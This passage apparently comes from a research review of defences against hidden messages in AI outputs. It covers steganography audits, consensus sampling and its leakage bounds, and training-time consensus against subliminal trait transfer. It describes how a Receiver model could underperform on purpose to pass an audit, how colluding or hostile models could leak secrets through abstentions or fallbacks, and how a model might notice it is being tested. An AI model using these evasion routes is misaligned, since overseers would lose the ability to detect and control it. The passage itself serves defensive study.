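A Sentinel that meets both conditions may be hard to find. A close relative of the suspect is likely to have similar abilities, but it may also be able to read the code, as the original GPT-4.1 could. If the Sentinel is the suspect itself, the gap is zero. The gap would also be zero if the Sentinel were a base model that already had the code before the suspect training and could read what it wrote. An unrelated model is less likely to share the code, but it may fail for other reasons, as GPT-5 did when it returned empty answers.

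In their appendix, Anwar and colleagues prove that a weak Sentinel can produce a gap even when the text contains no hidden code. In their example, the text shows a number equal to 0 or 1 plus some random noise, and the reader must say whether the original was 0 or 1. A Receiver that answers "1" whenever the number is above one half is right 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that can only answer "1" is right 50% of the time, which gives a gap of 19 percentage points.

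Anwar and colleagues reply that the gap correctly reveals a Sentinel unfit for the job, so they don't regard this as a flaw in the theory. Since an auditor would see only the number, they advise comparing several Sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with the most capable ones, a hidden code becomes a more likely explanation than a weak reader. This advice is sensible, but the GPT-5 experiment shows that general ability doesn't guarantee a good reading. The auditor would also have to look at the answers, as the researchers did.

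They also suggest keeping the Sentinel permanently fixed, for example by using human readers or models with a human level of understanding. This would make the standard stable and suit an overseer who wants reasoning to stay legible to people. It would also change what the measure means, because a correct mathematical argument too advanced for the readers would count as steganographic even if the model had written it as clearly as possible.

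### Tasks that miss the message

The auditor must also choose a task on which the hidden information matters. Anwar and colleagues accept that the risk of choosing the wrong task is a key shortcoming of the measure. They propose using many tasks, each based on a specific threat, much as security testers try a range of known attacks. They also hope for versions that need no task, such as asking both readers to fill in missing parts of a text, or comparing what the two readers write after reading it.

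Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of tasks can reveal every hidden message. For any such list, some message produces a gap only on a task outside it. In the proof, the message is a random bit unrelated to the listed tasks, and the further task is to name that bit. But a message that escapes the whole list is useless for every task on it, and each new task can only reduce the number of messages that escape. How reassuring this is depends on whether the list includes what the accomplice wants to know.

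The measure is designed to exclude messages that don't help with the task. A watermark, for example, produces no gap on a maths problem, because knowing which company's model wrote the text doesn't help anyone solve it. Anwar and colleagues see this as an advantage for safety work. The length of a message doesn't determine the size of the gap, so even a single bit can produce a large one if an important decision depends on it.

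Even the right task can miss a hidden message if the readers lack relevant context. For example, one version of the letter-writing model chooses its word by combining the customer's tone with the state of the account. An accomplice who sees only the reply is right about the investigation half the time. If he also sees the customer's letter, he is right every time, while a reader who doesn't know the rule still has to guess. Including the letter therefore raises the gap between the two readers from 0 to 50 percentage points.

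Anwar and colleagues prove a general theorem by the same means. They conclude that an audit should reproduce the conditions of real use as closely as possible. This may be difficult when the model browses the web or uses other software, since the missing fact could be anything it finds there. The missing fact could also be whether the model has detected that it is being tested.

The gap also does not reveal information that the Receiver will use only after the audit has ended. If the accomplice keeps a list of the accounts under investigation and does nothing for a year, an audit that watches what he does with each letter would find nothing. Anwar and colleagues consider this the main security weakness of their approach. They point out that it matters less for a model's reasoning about a single question, because the answer follows immediately, but they offer no remedy for cases where the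 effect comes later.

### A Receiver that plays ignorant

The auditor needs a Receiver as well as a Sentinel. When a model uses a code in its own reasoning, the Receiver is that same model, which the auditor can run. If the message is for another reader, she may not have access to that reader. She could use the model that wrote the text instead, but the loan experiment suggests that a model can't always read information it has encoded.

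A Receiver that knows about the audit could also do badly on purpose, so that its gain looks no larger than the Sentinel's. Anwar and colleagues reply that this is harder than cheating on an ordinary test, because the Receiver has to match the Sentinel's score. If it ignored its own reasoning altogether, it would attract attention. The auditor can make the score harder to match by keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or by using several Sentinels. She can also combine the measure with existing methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

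This reply works best when the text also contains plenty of open information, as in the coin puzzles and the loan summaries. To escape detection there, the Receiver must do about as well as an innocent reader would, and it may not know how well that is. The reply is less convincing for the company's letters, because nothing in them openly reveals whether the account is under investigation and every innocent reader has to guess. The Receiver can therefore escape detection by tossing a coin, whichever Sentinel the auditor has chosen.

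## Sampling only what several models agree on

An operator can limit hidden messages without finding them, by releasing only replies that several models could plausibly have written. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for this and prove how much can still get through. Even the most capable overseer cannot detect some hidden messages in the finished text, so their algorithm compares the probabilities that different models give to the same reply. A model that hides a message gives the replies containing it much higher probabilities than ordinary models do.

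In the simplest case, two models independently write exactly the same reply. If either of them is honest, an honest model would have written that reply anyway, so the operator can release it without knowing which one to trust. Exact matches are very rare in long replies, so the algorithm instead looks for replies to which the models assign similar probabilities.

### How the algorithm works

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. She also sets R, the number of tries. In each try, the algorithm picks one of the models at random and has it write a reply. It then works out how probable that reply is under every model and accepts it with probability

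(mean of the s lowest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm rejects R replies in a row, it abstains and the user gets no answer.

Suppose three models, two of them assumed safe, assign a reply probabilities of 0.010, 0.008 and 0.9. The two lowest average 0.009 and all three average 0.306, so the algorithm accepts the reply with probability 0.009/0.306, or about 0.03. The third model is far more likely than the others to write this reply, as we would expect if it contained a hidden message.

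Now suppose the probabilities are 0.010, 0.008 and 0. The two lowest average 0.004 and all three average 0.006, so the algorithm accepts with probability 0.67. A hostile model can therefore make an ordinary reply less likely by assigning it probability 0, but can't block it. If the operator assumed only one safe model, the hostile model could block the reply, because the algorithm would then compare only the lowest probability, here 0, with the average of all three.

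The algorithm also rejects excellent replies that only one model could have written. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

### What the guarantee limits

The chance that a try proposes a particular reply is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the mean of the s lowest, which can't exceed the mean for any s models, including the safe ones. Adding this up over any set of unsafe replies, and over R tries, gives

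chance of an unsafe reply ≤ R × (average chance for the s safest models)

Kalai and colleagues credit Anastasiia Struss with correcting a mistake in their proof of this bound.

The operator doesn't have to specify which replies are unsafe, because the bound holds for every set of replies. For example, the set could contain all texts that decode to a particular 20-bit secret. If an honest model writes such a text by accident about once in a million replies, the algorithm with R = 4 does so at most about four times in a million.

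Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information a hostile model can send. They show that the algorithm behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R replies in advance and the hostile models could only influence which one the algorithm releases, or whether it abstains. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so each response leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits. The limit is 1 bit for R = 1, about 2.3 bits for R = 4 and 4 bits for R = 15.

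These limits apply to each response separately, and Kalai and colleagues warn that leakage can accumulate over many responses. At 2.3 bits per response, a 20-digit card number (67 bits) could in principle leak in 29 responses.

The limit doesn't help the letter-writing company, whose secret is a single bit per letter, but the algorithm does better than its limit in this case. Suppose two of three models choose "but" or "however" based on the customer's tone, the third chooses based on whether the account is under investigation, and the letters are otherwise identical. When the third model disagrees with the other two, its word has probabilities 0, 0 and 1 under the three models, so the algorithm never accepts it. The other word has probabilities 1, 1 and 0, and the algorithm has a one-half chance of returning it in one try.

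The released letters therefore always follow the tone, but an accomplice who sees the customer's letter still learns something whenever the algorithm abstains. It can abstain only when the models disagree, and for a casual letter this happens only if the account is under investigation. With one try, abstentions leak about 0.31 bits per letter. With four tries, they are rarer and the leak falls to about 0.03 bits, even though the guaranteed limit rises from 1 bit to 2.3.

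### Tests on random strings and pictures

Kalai and colleagues first tried the algorithm on strings of 64 zeros and ones. One safe source chose each digit by a fair coin toss, and another chose 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source encoded a secret by fixing between 1 and 16 of the digits, at positions known only to someone with the key.

The algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly. A string carrying a 16-bit secret is about 65,000 times as probable under the unsafe source as under the fair one, so the algorithm accepts it only about once in 20,000 proposals. It hardly suppresses a one-bit secret, because half of all strings from the fair source contain it by chance.

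The second test used pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as a series of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its pictures. The third source's pictures also looked ordinary, but a decoder with the key recovered the number from all 150.

| Method | Returned a picture with a hidden number | Abstained |
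|---|---|---|
| Picking a source at random | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0% | 10% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check because they made the hostile source deliberately simple. For a given prompt and key, it gave probability one to a single picture, which made its pictures very easy to reject.

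The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they agreed more than different honest models would. With identical sources, each try should succeed half the time, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 13% and 6% for one to four tries, roughly what the test found.

The hostile source also seems to have used the same underlying model, changing only how it drew the tokens. If so, an operator who calculated a picture's probability from the model's weights would have got an ordinary value, and the algorithm would have accepted the picture. The algorithm rejected these pictures because it had the hostile source's true probabilities, which depend on the key. The guarantee assumes that a model's stated probabilities match how it samples. An operator can ensure this by running the weights and drawing the tokens herself, so that any hidden message has to come from the policy.

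### How overlap shrinks with length

The overlap of two models is the probability mass that they place on the same replies:

overlap = Σ min[p₁(y), p₂(y)]

where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities they give to reply y. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same reply. With three models, if the two safe ones overlap by 0.2, each try succeeds at least 10% of the time, whatever the third does. The chance of abstaining is then at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 tries and 1% for 44. But allowing 44 tries multiplies the bound on risk by 44 and raises the limit on leakage to 5.5 bits.

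For long replies, overlap can be far smaller than 0.2. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most

Σ √[p₁(y) · p₂(y)]

which statisticians call the Bhattacharyya coefficient. If one honest model writes "but" half the time and another writes it 64% of the time, the coefficient for that choice is √(0.5 × 0.64) + √(0.5 × 0.36) = 0.99. This is a small difference in style. But the coefficients multiply along a text, and if the coefficient is 0.99 at every token, the overlap over 1,000 tokens is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Against a hostile third model that gives these replies no support, the algorithm would need at least 32,000 tries to answer half the time.

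Real models may not differ anew at each token. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, so two models that punctuate differently may agree on the rest of a text once the first few marks are in place. If they differ only in how they choose those first marks, a longer text doesn't reduce the overlap between them any further.

Commercial models, however, seem to overlap very little. No classifier can tell two equally common sources apart with an accuracy above 1 − overlap/2. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished ChatGPT from DeepSeek with 97.2% accuracy, so these two models overlapped by at most about 6% on whole responses. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the overlap was at most about 0.2%. An operator who combined these models would see many abstentions even if none of them were hiding messages, so an abstention is poor evidence of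 a hidden message.

### A method from copyright protection

Consensus sampling extends a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) to prevent models from reproducing protected works. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its output diverges by at most k bits from that of a safe model trained without the work. Under the strictest version of this measure, the model can be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output.

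To build such a model, the developer splits the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, trains a model on each half, and samples each output in proportion to the lower of the probabilities the two models give it. The combined model is k-near access-free with k = −log₂(overlap). Suppose each model recites its own memorised work half the time and otherwise samples from an ordinary distribution that both share. Each model gives zero probability to the other's memorised work, so the combined model never recites either.

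This method has a better-founded reference than consensus sampling. For any protected work, the developer can tell from the training files that one of the models never saw it, as long as she has removed duplicates. She can't search the files in the same way for whatever might give a model a hidden purpose.

Vyas and colleagues also measured how much two honest models differ. They trained two models of the same size on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. With 350 million parameters per model, k averaged 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 85% on a single token. With 125 million, k averaged 0.508 bits, which corresponds to an overlap of 70%.

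Overlap on a whole text would be much lower. Vyas and colleagues also combined the models by multiplying their probabilities and taking the square root. The divergence of this blend from the two models implies an average Bhattacharyya coefficient of at most about 0.98 per token for the larger pair. If every token were like the average, two honest models trained by the same method would overlap by less than one part in 500 million over 1,000 tokens. The larger models agreed more than the smaller ones, so today's far larger models might agree even more, but Vyas and colleagues didn't test this.

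Vyas and colleagues combined their language models one token at a time, which avoids having to find a whole text that both support. But the allowed divergence then grows with the text's length. At 0.228 bits per token, it reaches 228 bits after 1,000 tokens. This is acceptable for copyright, because a typical text of that length contains more than 3,000 bits and a few copied bits don't infringe anyone's rights. It is far too much for secrets, because 228 bits could hold three of the card numbers from the picture test.

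Even a small leak allowed in each reply adds up over many replies. Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can be k-near access-free for an arbitrarily small k and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data by asking enough questions. For k = 0.01, each reply could be a coin toss that comes up heads 50.35% or 49.65% of the time, depending on one bit of the data. After about 110,000 tosses, the user would know that bit with 99% confidence. Any limit on single replies, including the one for consensus sampling, therefore also needs a limit on the number of replies.

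### Making honest models agree more often

Kalai and colleagues regard low overlap as the main problem for future research and suggest several ways to raise it. The simplest is to use the method where there are few possible answers. If two models approve a loan with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A bank could therefore apply consensus sampling to the decision, though less easily to a written explanation of it.

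For longer texts, one proposal is to steer all the models towards one standard distribution. This distribution could come from a small model that the operator thinks is too limited to hide anything harmful. Larger models could give the small model short hints, or judge whether its finished answer is valid. Developers could also train the larger models to stay close to the small model's distribution. A short hint can still carry a hidden message, but it has less room for one than a full reply.

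The operator could also loosen the test by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it adds L bits to the limit on leakage and multiplies the bound on risk by 2^L, which is about a thousand when L is 10. Kalai and colleagues argue that the bounds may be too pessimistic in practice, because an adversary who doesn't know the other models will find it hard to imitate them. That is plausible if the adversary has no access to those models, but anyone can study a model whose weights are public.

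### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that never abstains. It keeps each rejected reply and its acceptance probability. If all R tries fail, it shortlists up to s of these replies with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted reply, it adds up the k − s highest model probabilities, then returns the reply with the largest total.

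The risk bound gains an extra term:

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the fallback)

where Z is the chance that a single try succeeds. The extra term is negligible if Z is reasonably large and the operator allows many tries. If Z is 0.00002 and R is 10, though, 99.98% of replies come from the fallback and the original guarantee covers almost nothing.

The fallback can also favour a hidden message. With R = 2, the algorithm could reject both replies from the earlier example. If there are three models and s = 2, the fallback then compares only the highest probability that any model assigns to each reply. This is 0.010 for the ordinary reply and 0.9 for the suspicious one, so the fallback returns the suspicious one.

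The experiments simulated unsafe models by distorting the output distributions of ordinary ones and recorded whether each released reply came from a safe model. The table's shares for unsafe models are 100% minus the reported figures.

| Condition | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
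| Fewer than half unsafe | Reliable version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 16% | 12% | 73% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 68% | 32% | 0% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents these results as a fivefold gain in safety because it counts an abstention as a failure. For someone worried about hidden messages, the share of replies from unsafe models matters more, and the reliable version had a higher share in every condition. The original algorithm still did badly under collusion, since most of the few replies it released came from unsafe models. Neither figure measures how many replies were harmful, because an unsafe model can also write an ordinary reply that the safe models would have written.

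A further addition applies when somebody discovers that a released reply was unsafe. The system identifies the model that gave that reply the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. In simulations, the model identified this way was unsafe about 90% of the time. But somebody must first recognise that the reply is unsafe, which is difficult when a message is well hidden.

### Agreement among training sources

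Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use agreement during training to keep out unwanted traits, including those that spread by subliminal learning. A developer buys several datasets for the same task from different suppliers and trains a separate copy of one base model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then rewrite the answers together, token by token, and a fresh copy of the base model, called the student, learns from the rewritten answers. The student runs as a single model, which takes much less computation than running all the teachers for every token.

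Narang and colleagues mainly compare two rules for combining the teachers' probabilities. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. The base-relative rule changes the base model's probability only if every teacher moves it in the same direction, and then applies the smallest of their changes. Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 0.10, one teacher raises this to 0.40, and another lowers it to 0.05. The minimum rule uses 0.05, while the base-relative rule keeps 0.10. Both rules then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

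In one test, two datasets both taught the student model to end its replies with a joke. One also contained number lists from a model with a preference for pandas, and the other contained lists from a model with a preference for eagles. The student trained with the base-relative rule ended 86% of its replies with a joke, but named the two animals only 0.55 percentage points more often, combined, than the base model did. In a test on Kimi K2.6 that used system prompts to supply the preferences and had no student, the same rule cut the excess preference from 34–41% to 1.5%.

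Narang and colleagues also tried consensus sampling on whole replies. In a test where each teacher started its replies with its own label, such as "Eagle:", consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because the teachers almost never wrote the same opening. Their token-level minimum rule dropped both labels and kept the jokes in 305 of 320 replies. In the animal test, consensus sampling rarely abstained but let through more of the preference than the base-relative rule.

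Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When one of four datasets omitted the jokes, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 replies. A quorum rule, which gives each token the highest probability that at least three teachers support, restored them in 104. The minimum rule can also remove behaviour that teachers share but word differently. When one teacher introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", jokes appeared in only 5 of 128 replies. Letting similar continuations count as support for each other raised this to 111.

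The quorum rule is less safe when several teachers share a fault. Narang and colleagues taught one, two or three of four teachers to give bad medical advice. With a quorum of three, the combined model gave bad advice in 1 of 80 replies when one teacher was bad, 13 when two were, and 36 when three were. Two bad teachers did some harm even though they fell short of the quorum. With the base-relative rule, students gave bad advice in no more than 5% of replies even when three of the four teachers were bad.

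These tests covered habits, preferences and bad advice, but not codes that carry a secret from the prompt. Egan and colleagues add that the method doesn't stop a model from learning a trait from any single dataset. Narang and colleagues haven't tested suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it. They also warn that one supplier could pose as several and create false agreement.

### How independent are the models?

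If two of the three letter-writing models follow the secret, consensus sampling returns their word and never the honest model's. The method therefore needs enough safe models and, in particular, few models that share a hidden purpose. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of having that purpose. If these chances are independent, two or more models have it in about 0.7% of cases. If all three would get it from the same training data, that rises to 5%, and the second and third models add no protection.

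Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against back doors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to override a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same back door in more than k − s models, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models because they already share the weakness.

A hidden trait could also spread between models without an attacker, through subliminal learning. Rewording the training text doesn't prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases raised a model's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by about 18 when it contradicted the preference. So far, the evidence for transfer through paraphrases comes only from pairs of the same model, so an ensemble of several versions of one base model is the most exposed.

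Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't make the models independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

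Models agreed on more of their errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. An operator who relied on company names would have treated them as independent.

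Random choice among wrong answers is a weak standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 recent models on ten sets of questions. On their scale, 0 means that two models fail together no more than expected and 1 is the maximum.

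They also measured how differently the models write by testing how well a compression program could use patterns in one model's text to shorten another's. The most similar pairs by this measure scored 0.167 for failing together, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. Comparing the meanings of the texts did not help to pick independent pairs, because the most similar and most different pairs scored almost the same, 0.141 and 0.139.

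Shared wrong answers often have innocent causes, such as a mistake that many websites repeat, so these results don't measure how likely two models are to share a hidden purpose. They suggest that an operator should check how differently models behave before counting them as independent. But choosing models that write differently is also likely to reduce their overlap, so the operator would be better protected against a shared trait but would see more abstentions.
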